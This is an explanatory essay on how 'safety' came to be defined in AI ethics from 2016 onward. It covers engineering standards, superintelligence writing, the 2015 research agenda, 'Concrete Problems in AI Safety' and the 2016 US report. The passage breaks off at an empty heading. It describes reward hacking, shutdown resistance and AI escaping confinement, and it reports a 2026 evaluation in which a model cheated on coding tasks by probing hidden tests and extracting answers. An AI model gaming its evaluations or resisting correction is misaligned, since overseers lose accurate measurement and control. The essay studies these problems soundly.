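# What "safety" means in AI ethics principles: robustness, reliability and loss of control, 2016–2026

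## What did "safety" mean before the AI principles?

AI ethics principles are published lists of norms for artificial intelligence, usually non-binding. Companies, governments, professional bodies and campaigns issued dozens of them between 2016 and 2019, and most include "safety", "security" or both. The word "safety" already had two established uses. Engineers had applied it to machines, vehicles and chemical plants for decades, and had defined it in international standards. Since the early 2000s, a much smaller group of writers had applied it to AI systems more capable than people, and they meant something closer to the survival of the human species. The two uses came together in the research agendas of 2015 and 2016, just as the first principles appeared.

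### A blade under a cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a joint guide for committees that write about safety. *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The guide's first edition used "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a phrase taken from a general vocabulary of 1986. Harm is injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society.

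IEC (2004), in a beginner's guide to its standard IEC 61508, uses "functional safety" to mean the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Its example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator has to lift to clean the blade. The blade is the hazard. The harm could be a bruise or an amputated hand, and the risk also depends on how often someone lifts the cover, which might be many times a day or less than once a month. The builders therefore fit an interlock that cuts power to the motor and applies a brake when the cover rises by 5 mm, so that the blade stops within one second. IEC calls this a safety function. A blade that could be removed for washing, so that nobody had to reach into the machine, would also make the machine safer, but that would not be functional safety.

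*Reliability* is the probability that a system does what its specification requires, under stated conditions and for a stated time. The specification states what the system is supposed to do, which here means 5 mm and one second. IEC 61508 applies almost the same idea to safety functions and calls it "safety integrity". IEC (2022), an overview of the standard, sorts safety integrity into four levels. A level 1 function cuts the frequency of the harm by a factor of between 10 and 100, level 2 by between 100 and 1,000, and so on up to 100,000 at level 4. The interlock on the blade gets level 2. If a fatal accident would happen about once in 10 years without protection, a function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 cuts that to about once in 800 years, but doesn't make the accident less severe.

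ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines sixteen terms, but robustness and security are not among them. *Robustness* is the degree to which a system keeps performing as specified when inputs or conditions change, by chance or by attack. The interlock is robust if it still works when there is flour in the hinge and the supply voltage dips. IEC lists voltage disturbances, temperature and electromagnetic interference among the causes of dangerous failure. *Security* is the protection of a system and its data against deliberate interference. Under Guide 51, a worker wedging the switch to clean faster is reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the designer has to plan for it. But according to the 2004 guide, IEC 61508 does not cover precautions against unauthorised people, such as a saboteur who cuts the brake wire. A clause that requires "safety and security" therefore combines two tasks that IEC 61508 kept separate.

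ISO and IEC warn that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which no product is. They tell drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add nothing and to name the objective instead, such as a "protective helmet" rather than a safety helmet, or a "slip resistant" floor covering rather than a safe one. In Electropedia's *safety* entry, IEC adds that the meaning can change when the word is combined with another, slightly in "product safety" and completely in "workers safety". "AI safety" is another such compound, and nobody had settled how the meaning would change there.

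A safety system can also fail because its specification is wrong. The IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents in which control systems failed. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of cases, and design and implementation in 15%. The 44% represents only about fifteen incidents, all from process plants and machinery, so the percentage is rough. It still illustrates that an interlock can do exactly what its specification requires and someone can still lose a finger, if whoever wrote "5 mm" should have written "3 mm".

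### "Friendly", "safe" and "control"

The Guide 51 definition sets no upper limit on harm. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a very large scale, and an existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Both are risks of harm to people that few would call tolerable, so the definition covers them. The method is harder to apply to these risks. ISO and IEC explain "safe" as protection from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, and they suggest evaluating a risk by comparison with similar products, which don't exist for a machine more capable than its makers.

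The people who wrote about such machines started instead from the machine's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), wrote of "Friendly AI". In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2014, first published in the philosophy journal *Topoi* in August 2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the same institute, explain that "Friendliness" is the term of art for a machine whose primary goal is human welfare, correctly defined. Friendliness in this sense has little to do with reliability, since they feared a system that would pursue the wrong goal with perfect reliability.

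Yampolskiy and Fox start from what the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. A very capable system therefore need not have goals that favour people. A system with a goal also has reason to protect it, because if the goal changed, the system would be less likely to achieve the original one. They illustrate this with an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. Almost any goal takes matter and energy, which people also need. They argue that a system far more powerful than people would win the competition for these resources, and humanity would die out as a side effect, without any malice on the system's part.

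The economist Robin Hanson answered that people need not care much what the machines want, so long as both live under a law that protects property. Yampolskiy and Fox reply that law works on those who fear punishment or gain from trade, and that a system able to evade monitoring and resist punishment does neither. Their reply is good if the gap in power is as wide as they suppose. They attribute this gap to repeated self-improvement, in which each machine designs a better one, but at the crucial step they assume it "by hypothesis". A reader who expects many moderately powerful systems, each able to check the others, has no reason yet to give up Hanson's view.

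"Safe" then means something stricter than it does for the blade. Yampolskiy and Fox want goals that stay stable through thousands of generations of self-improvement. Ideally, each generation would also prove that it and its next upgrade are safe. They acknowledge that Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a consistent formal system can prove about its own soundness, may rule out such proofs, that errors multiply as systems grow more complex, and that a single bug would void the guarantee. Some of the researchers they cite think the problem has no solution. An engineer with a level 2 interlock expects occasional failures and has judged their rate acceptable. No failure rate is acceptable here, because nobody would be left to repair the machine after the first failure.

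"Control" meant, first of all, keeping the system in a box. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom proposed an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. Yampolskiy had already described what a safe question would look like. In his example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to test, and asks the machine which to try first. People devised both cures, so neither can be a trick, and the answer needs only one bit for each option, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Bad advice would delay the cure by three years. Yudkowsky thought that a machine cleverer than its gatekeeper would talk its way out of any box, and Yampolskiy and Fox accepted boxes only as a stopgap. They all wanted to prevent *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer correct, constrain or stop an AI system. Unlike a blade fitted with a brake,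 a system that makes plans could perhaps disable its own safeguards.

Yampolskiy and Fox borrowed the phrase "safety engineering" to name a new field, "AI Safety Engineering", but they borrowed little else from the older one. Their references include Asimov, Hobbes and the Unabomber's manifesto but no safety standard, and they have no equivalent of tolerable risk. They do share one principle with safety engineering, though they don't remark on it. ISO and IEC put inherently safe design first, guards second and instructions to the user last, because even well-designed guards can fail or people can get round them. Yampolskiy and Fox put giving an AI good goals ahead of confining it for the same reason.

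Some of the engineering came later. MIRI (2014) published *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, an introduction to the subject, in August of that year. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can pursue goals across a very wide range of situations.) The person who also posted it to a discussion forum told regular readers that probably only its account of verification and validation, the ordinary means by which engineers check a system, would be new to them. This passing remark suggests that people who had read about AI safety for years had not come across these engineering tools in that reading.

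### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit that works to reduce existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico in the first days of 2015 and circulated an open letter there. Press reports at the time described it as an attempt by the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, to find common ground between researchers who saw superintelligence as a threat to humanity and those who felt that such talk maligned their field. The list of signatories in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) supports this description, since it includes Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Norvig as well as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy.

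The letter stated this common ground without the words "safe", "safety" or "superintelligence". Its signatories recommend research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". People around the letter did use the word "safety". In *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk counted over 70 "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" among the first signatories. The safety researchers it named were Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser. Four days later Elon Musk gave $10 million for research along the letter's lines. The campaign Stop Killer Robots reported that he had signed because "AI safety is important". In January 2015, then, "AI safety researcher" could still mean someone who wrote about superintelligence, as distinct from an AI scientist.

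The details were in an attached research agenda, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted with help from many others. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey held a fellowship on machine superintelligence at Oxford. The agenda also covers jobs, law, weapons and privacy, but the part on safety has four headings, each used once for the short term and once for the long term.

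| Heading | The designer's question | Short-term research | Long-term research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proofs about software and self-driving cars | Proofs about systems that modify themselves |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Specifications without unwanted results | Systems that learn human values |
| Security | How do I stop manipulation by outsiders? | Fewer exploitable flaws, detection of intruders | Containers for systems that may misbehave |
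| Control | I built it wrong; can I fix it? | Handover between vehicle and driver | Systems that do not resist shutdown |

Verification aims to prove that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the blade, φ might be a clean switch and a steady power supply, and ψ the stop within one second. Engineers can already do this for some software. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel mathematically proven to meet its specification. Robots are harder to verify because their designers know the environment only in part, and learning systems are harder still. The long-term problem is a more sober version of Yampolskiy and Fox's earlier worry about systems that rewrite themselves. Such a system would have to verify a successor much like itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious way of doing so.

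A verified system can fail people in two ways, and this is where validity comes in. The assumption φ may be false, as when flour jams the switch. Or ψ may be the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues take their example from the textbook: a robot vacuum cleaner, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, dumps its container and cleans up the same dirt again and again. Its designers should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against. Under the same heading, twenty years or more further out as many then saw it,

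 they put the goals of far more capable systems. Writing human preferences out in full looked hopeless to them (they ask the reader to imagine a utility function that encompasses an entire body of law), and a sophisticated agent might take control of its own reward signal instead of earning the reward. The vacuum cleaner and the superintelligence have the same fault, and only the cost differs.

In the short term, security meant dealing with flaws like Heartbleed, the 2014 bug that exposed data on web servers. In the long term, it meant confining the AI system itself, the earlier idea of the "box", now called "containers". Russell and colleagues write that defenders would face attacks from "within" a system as well as from outside. An engineer would not have classed attacks from within as a security problem, because the attacker is the system itself.

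Of the four, control covers the widest range of problems. In the short term it concerned vehicles and weapons, and how a person takes over from the machine in time. For the long term, Russell and colleagues draw on the argument, made by Bostrom and others, that a system which picks the best actions for a task will tend to avoid whatever would stop it from completing that task, including its own deactivation. They call a system without this tendency "corrigible". They also quote Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of AI, which included "Loss of Control of AI systems" among its topics, and cite an expert panel of 2008–09 that reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion". Without trying to settle the matter, they argue that a non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down.

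The mixture of everyday engineering and superintelligence is even stranger in a longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. The survey asks whether ordinary software-engineering standards might do more than formal proof to make a superintelligence project safe. It also asks which bugs would be most hazardous in such a project, and lists integer overflow as one candidate.

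Grouping everything under "robust and beneficial" did not satisfy everyone. When Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) republished the agenda that February in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, they added to the conclusion that critics had called it "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest".

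## How did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" define safety?

In June 2016, four months after Russell, Dewey and Tegmark republished their agenda, six machine-learning researchers released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which took up one part of that agenda and left out most of the rest. The paper was about *accidents*, which it defined as cases where a system built for some task, perhaps only loosely stated, behaves in unintended and harmful ways because of a wrong objective, a careless learning process or an implementation error. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was then at Google Brain with Chris Olah and Dan Mané. The other three researchers worked at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

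"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives no general definition of safety. Early on, it introduces "AI safety", in quotation marks, as the public's name for reducing the risk of accidents. It supports work on privacy, fairness, security and economics but treats these as other subjects. A footnote classes a criminal fooling a face-recognition system as a security problem, and a criminal training a "smart hacker" program as a problem of abuse. The paper's notion of safety is narrower than the ISO and IEC definition because it mostly excludes foreseeable misuse, and vaguer because it sets no level of tolerable risk.

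### A robot that cleans offices

Amodei and his co-authors sort accidents by where in the design process the fault arose. A machine-learning system usually has an *objective function*, a formula that scores how well it is doing, and training adjusts the system to raise the score. The score might be the share of words a speech recognizer gets right, or the share of Go games a system wins. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, so that even a perfect learner with infinite data would do harm. Or the designer may know the right objective, or be able to ask a person, but checking it often is impractical. Or the objective may be right, but the system learns badly from poor data or does damage while it is still learning. Amodei and his co-authors derive five problems from these three sources and illustrate each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

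A wrong objective that leaves something out leads to *negative side effects*. For example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way and its score doesn't depend on vases.

A wrong objective can also lead to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measured objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from people who might point out a new one. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more, like the vacuum cleaner in the 2015 agenda. If it is rewarded for using bleach, which normally goes with cleaning, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In a real case the paper describes, an evolutionary algorithm set to produce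 a circuit that keeps time instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby PC.

*Scalable oversight* concerns an objective that takes too much effort to check every time. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones. It could always get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but that would make it impractical. So it has to learn from a few answers, or from an easily measured substitute such as visible dirt, which isn't quite what the owner cares about. One proposed experiment would show a learning system its reward in only 10% of its attempts and test whether it learns nearly as fast as when it sees every reward.

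The last two problems concern the learning process. *Safe exploration* is needed because a learner has to try actions whose results it can't predict. The cleaning robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but they could hardly list everything that might go wrong with a system that runs a power grid. Here "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does cite formal definitions of safety, in which the system either stays where it can undo its actions or keeps the probability of a very large loss below some small value. The second definition is the closest the paper comes to the engineer's tolerable risk.

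*Distributional shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. For example, a cleaning robot trained in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash an office pet with soap. The system learns on a distribution *p*₀ and works on another, *p*\*. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asks that it often perform well on *p*\* and detect when it is performing badly. One known remedy is to weight each training example *x* by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. This works only if the same input still calls for the same output, that is, if *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*). The paper says that this assumption can't be tested and that, if it is false, the system may fail without warning.

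### The vase and the mug

Side effects are hard to prevent because a designer cannot list everything a robot should leave alone. The designer can deduct points for breaking a vase, but the office also has sockets, walls and plants. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider a general penalty on changing the environment, which they call an impact regularizer. The robot loses more points for bigger changes, so it should prefer ways of doing the job that leave the room much as it was. The designer still has to define what counts as a change.

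The simplest definition is the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's current state, *s*ᵢ, and its state when the robot began, *s*₀. In an example with invented numbers, the robot earns 10 points for carrying a box straight across the room, through the vase, and 9 for going round. It loses 2 points for each object that has changed. The box moves either way, so its penalty doesn't affect the choice and is left out here. Breaking the vase then earns 8 points and going round earns 9, so the robot goes round.

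Then an employee takes her mug to the kitchen. The room is now further from *s*₀, and the robot loses 2 points for something it didn't do. It can regain them by bringing the mug back, or avoid losing them by blocking the door. The penalty was meant to make the robot harmless, but it gives the robot a reason to interfere with people. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out that an agent with this penalty would resist every source of change, including the natural course of events and the actions of anyone else.

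A better penalty compares two futures. The designer predicts what the room will be like if the robot follows its actual policy (its rule for choosing actions), and what it would be like under a passive policy, π_null, in which the robot just stands there. The penalty applies only to the difference. The employee takes her mug to the kitchen in both futures, so the robot isn't penalized for the mug being moved. The vase breaks only if the robot follows its actual policy, so the robot is still penalized for breaking it.

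This removes the worst fault, but it assumes that standing still is harmless. If a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops, it may drop the box on someone's foot. If that is what happens in the passive future, a robot that actually drops the box on someone's foot is not penalized, because the outcome is the same. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests replacing the passive policy with one that people already know to be safe, though not very good, and improving from there, which helps where such a policy exists.

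Measuring the distance between two states is also a problem, because the way the states are described determines what counts as damage. When a fan runs on a desk all day, the room changes constantly if its description includes the position of each blade, but stays the same if the description includes only "fan on".

Another idea is to penalise the robot for being in a position to do damage, so that it wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. A related measure, called empowerment, is roughly the amount of information that an agent can pass through its actions into the future state of the world. But empowerment doesn't reliably track potential harm. A button that cuts power to a million houses counts as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or not, while someone writing down everything the robot does gives it maximum empowerment. Penalising empowerment might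 also lead a robot to smash a vase now so that it no longer has the option later. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presents all these proposals as preliminary and says that none of them would replace testing.

### What "robustness and reliability" leaves out

Of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", only distributional shift has "robustness" in its name. Three others, side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight, concern the objective. Summarising the paper as "robustness and reliability" therefore covers cases where a system falls short of its instructions, but omits those where the instructions were wrong or checking the result was impractical. For example, a robot told only to "move the box" could do so reliably, even in poor light, and still break a vase every time.

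*Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), which announced the paper on Google's research blog, partly encouraged this reading. It referred to systems that "operate safely and reliably" and "work as intended". "As intended" covers the whole paper if it refers to what the designer had in mind, but an engineer could just as well take it to mean the written specification.

Some readers did keep all five problems. Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, covers each for the Future of Life Institute and groups side effects and reward hacking as "objective misspecification". Policy writers tended to keep less. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, report that people who worked on accident risk especially emphasized making systems interpretable and robust, and their typical accident is a self-driving car that misunderstands its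 surroundings. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), start from the fragility of machine learning, which makes even advanced tools fail unpredictably. That account doesn't fit the robot that breaks the vase, which isn't fragile and is quite predictable once its objective is known.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the distinction explicit. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small game worlds in which the agent sees a reward, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers actually want. The paper treats a problem as one of robustness if the two agree and as one of specification if they differ. In September 2018, DeepMind's Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened a new blog by dividing AI safety into specification, robustness and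 assurance, which covers the monitoring and control of a system in use (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). Under this division, robustness is one area of safety, and wrong objectives belong to another, specification.

Safety engineers recognised the idea. Rob Alexander of the University of York told a mailing list of system-safety specialists about DeepMind's terms for it, the "ideal" and the "revealed" specification. In *AI and safety*, Alexander (2018) added that the problem was not restricted to machine learning, or even to software, and that machine learning only provided new ways for it to arise. The British incidents in which a bad specification was the main cause of failure support his point. Machine learning does add a layer between the designer's intention and the system's behaviour. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* distinguishes the task the designer wants done,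 the proxy objective the designer gives the system, and what the system ends up doing. A language model's proxy objective, for example, is to predict the next word of a text, while its designer wants it to give a sensible answer to any question.

Reward hacking is now a practical problem for the people who measure AI systems. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR wanted to estimate the length of task the model could complete half the time. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods as cheating. Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that gave away the expected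 answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same test software. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with it excluded, and over 270 hours with it counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust, and adds that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI's own system card also acknowledges cheating. A test score isn't a training reward, but Sol, like the robot that turns off its camera, exploited the way its work was measured, and did so with considerable skill. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had proposed "trip wires", deliberate loopholes that would expose a cheating agent, and had warned that a capable agent might see through them. METR similarly worries that if later models misbehave much less,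 they may have learned to avoid detection.

### Why they set superintelligence aside

The 2016 paper's introduction cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example of the extreme scenarios that had dominated public discussion. Amodei and colleagues thought that one could discuss accidents without such scenarios, and that invoking them led to imprecise speculation. Near the end, they credit a "futurist community", including MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with studying some of the same problems, such as wireheading (a system's takeover of its own reward signal). But they found MIRI's work more philosophical and not much concerned with modern machine learning. Olah was blunter on the blog, calling most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

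That August, after moving to OpenAI, Amodei explained his own reasons in a conversation with Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, recorded in Conn's *Transcript* (2016). Amodei had come to safety through speech recognition, where a system could be almost as good as a person on clear, unaccented American speech but terrible on accents or background noise. He also mentioned Google's photo software, which had labelled black people as gorillas. He had found Bostrom and Yudkowsky's writing thought-provoking, but he wanted problems that gave him an "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher predicts a fault, tests for it, finds that the system has one part of it and not another, and tries again. He called his difference with people who worried about the long term "tactical".

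Olah called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" names three trends that would make them worse: more systems would learn by acting on their surroundings, those surroundings would become more complex, and the systems would have more autonomy. It says that a machine controlling an industrial process can cause harm that people "cannot necessarily correct or oversee". That is close to loss of control, which the paper also touches on when it mentions an agent that stops a person from shutting it down and one that could coerce the human who gives it rewards. The paper does not list loss of control as a sixth problem. Amodei told Baum that if an AI system more powerful than people had the problems in the paper, the result would be some of the scenarios that Bostrom describes.

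"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" assumed that faults in weak systems would resemble faults in strong ones. This seems to hold for reward hacking, since the cheating seen in 2026 is recognisably what the paper described. It's less clear for a system that hides its faults, because researchers then get no feedback, or the wrong feedback. Empirical work also depends on being able to try again after a failure, and Yampolskiy and Fox had feared a first failure that would make this impossible. Baum did not press Amodei on this.

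The paper was warmly received, by Amodei's account two months later. In Conn's recording, he recalls headlines like "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns". Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly dismissed long-term worries, told a reporter that these were the right people asking the right questions. People who did worry about the long term were also pleased. In the LessWrong forum thread *Concrete problems in AI safety*, one reader liked that the robot's failures were not like those in the Terminator films, because some people might then discuss them more seriously. Within months, the White House was using the paper too. These readers could all approve of "AI safety" without agreeing on its purpose. Etzioni could see it as ordinary engineering, while a reader of Bostrom could see it as a first step towards controlling a superintelligence.

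### Was it an accident?

The word "accident" drew more criticism than the five problems did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, political scientists who worked on AI governance at Oxford, objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, though they do not mention the 2016 paper. They argue that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that behaved in an unintended way. They propose also studying how a technology changes people's incentives and how incentives shape the technology, which they call a structural perspective. For example, on one reading that historians still dispute, interlocking railway timetables forced European governments into early, all-or-nothing mobilisation in 1914. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. AI could similarly weaken nuclear deterrence if it made hidden missiles and submarines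 easier to find, because a state that fears for its weapons has a reason to strike first.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply the same thinking to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in March 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. By their account, investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

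The Uber case arguably needs both explanations. The engineers were tempted to switch off the brake because it was too sensitive, and a better detector would have weakened the temptation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that more and better engineers might have helped, and they offer the structural view as a complement. The deterrence example is harder to answer because it involves no accident, so a complete solution to all five problems would not address it. Amodei and colleagues would probably have agreed, since they listed policy among the neighbouring subjects they did not cover in 2016. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), who include Dafoe, later listed structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, but they concentrate on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment.

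Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, tested three of the 2016 paper's five problems against real failures in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), a short workshop paper that seems to have been written around 2020. Their examples for safe exploration are the Tempe crash and a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in May 2016. The operator in the Uber was looking at a phone. Uber could check on its operators, but managers rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In Florida, Tesla's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any time but did not react, and the board named over-reliance on automation among the causes. In both cases a safety mechanism existed, but the people who should have used it did not. Raji and Dobbe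 add that these cars were in effect being tested on the public, so their makers expected them to fail, whereas the 2016 definition requires an *unexpected* result.

Raji and Dobbe's example for side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Subscribers sued because the contest exposed their private viewing records. The harm came from a company's decision about its product, not from a robot's mistake. For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe use IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so Watson was trained on guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to use. When a drug for tumours with a particular mutation was approved on results from 55 patients, doctors revised their guidelines. Only four of those patients had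 lung cancer, too few to change Watson's predictions. They present the end of the Houston project as a result of such weaknesses. The drug can't have been the reason, because they date it to 2018 and their source for the closure is from 2017.

The Netflix suit counts little against "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set privacy aside as a separate subject and never claimed that accidents were the whole of safety. The paper also said that the real aim in avoiding side effects was to avoid harming other people's interests. The car crashes are a stronger objection. Amodei and colleagues worry that human supervisors may be too few or too slow, but they don't consider that a supervisor may be looking at a phone, or that the supervisor's manager may not care. Calling a failure an accident needn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.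 But because the 2016 definition uses the word "unexpected", it is unclear whether a failure counts as an accident when the company knew its system would probably fail.

Dobbe returned to the argument about five years later in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), when governments had begun to build institutions around the word "safety". He argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators, its users and the organisation that runs it, and that reliability is related to safety but distinct from it. He draws on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, whose subject includes managers' attitudes, the licensing of critical staff and the law's effect on accident investigations, none of which is among the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

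## What did the US government mean by AI safety in 2016?

On 28 June 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted a workshop on safety and control for AI, where Dario Amodei spoke. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out the same month. OSTP was collecting material for a report, which appeared in October and quoted all five of the paper's problems in full. A federal research plan released with the report used the word "safety" more broadly.

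### A construction zone on a rainy night

The organisers' example was a self-driving vehicle in a highway construction zone on a rainy night. In the university's announcement, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, Spice (2016) adds that the vehicle needs to get a human driver's attention and hand over control. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had listed this handover as short-term research on control. According to the event's official page, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016), the problem gets harder if the vehicle keeps learning and changes its behaviour, and harder still if it meets other makers' systems that are also learning.

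Spice promised 17 experts from the research agencies of the US military and intelligence services, the National Security Council, Google, Microsoft, Uber, a car-parts maker and several universities. One was Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The announcement lists nobody from MIRI or Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

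The organisers wanted AI researchers to work with what they called the assurance community. Assurance means producing evidence, by testing, analysis or proof, that gives other people good reason to trust a system. A covered blade can be safe even if nobody has checked it, but without evidence nobody has assurance that it is. William Scherlis, who organised the workshop, thought that engineering habits in AI were still forming and that safety could become one of them without sacrificing too much functionality. There was also a commercial reason to work on safety. Carnegie Mellon University reported a belief among technical leaders that doubts about safety had become the main limit on exploiting AI, so progress on safety would let companies use more of it, sooner.

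### "Safety and Control"

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) connects safety with AI that controls physical equipment, and fairness with decisions about people, such as bail and hiring. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. Ed Felten of the Office of Science and Technology Policy co-chaired the subcommittee that developed it.

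Under the heading "Safety and Control", the council says practitioners should not deploy a system unless they have justified confidence that it is safe and controllable, with no "unacceptable risk of serious negative consequences". This is close to the ISO and IEC definition, but it also requires evidence, so even a safe system should not be deployed until someone can show that it is safe. None of the council's 23 recommendations makes this rule a general requirement.

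The council saw the main difficulty as moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory into an "open world" where unpredictable things happen. It then quoted the five problems, changing the example from an office-cleaning robot to a housecleaning one. It explained that a robot may be superhuman at finding dirt and still not know to keep a wet mop away from a socket, and that the overall problem is how to give machines common sense. Lack of common sense explains the mop example, but it explains reward hacking less well, because a robot that covers a mess with something opaque may understand what its owner wanted, but its score doesn't depend on that.

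Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, told the workshop that the best protection against unintended outcomes was a long list of possible bad outcomes, with a specialised test for each. The council's example of what happens without such tests is the photo software that labelled dark-skinned people as gorillas. Its developers had tested it, and it was right about a high percentage of all photos, but the overall figure didn't show this error. Moore's list would have caught the error only if somebody had thought to include it. Amodei and his co-authors had run into the same difficulty with side effects.

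The council also wanted AI to become a mature branch of engineering. Other fields, it argued, had moved from talented amateurs working by intuition to educated professionals with an established theory. It said the builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants could teach AI practitioners how to make a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Recommendation 19 asks AI and safety professionals to work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". Yampolskiy and Fox had used almost the same name four years earlier, but for work on superintelligence.

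### Answers from the public

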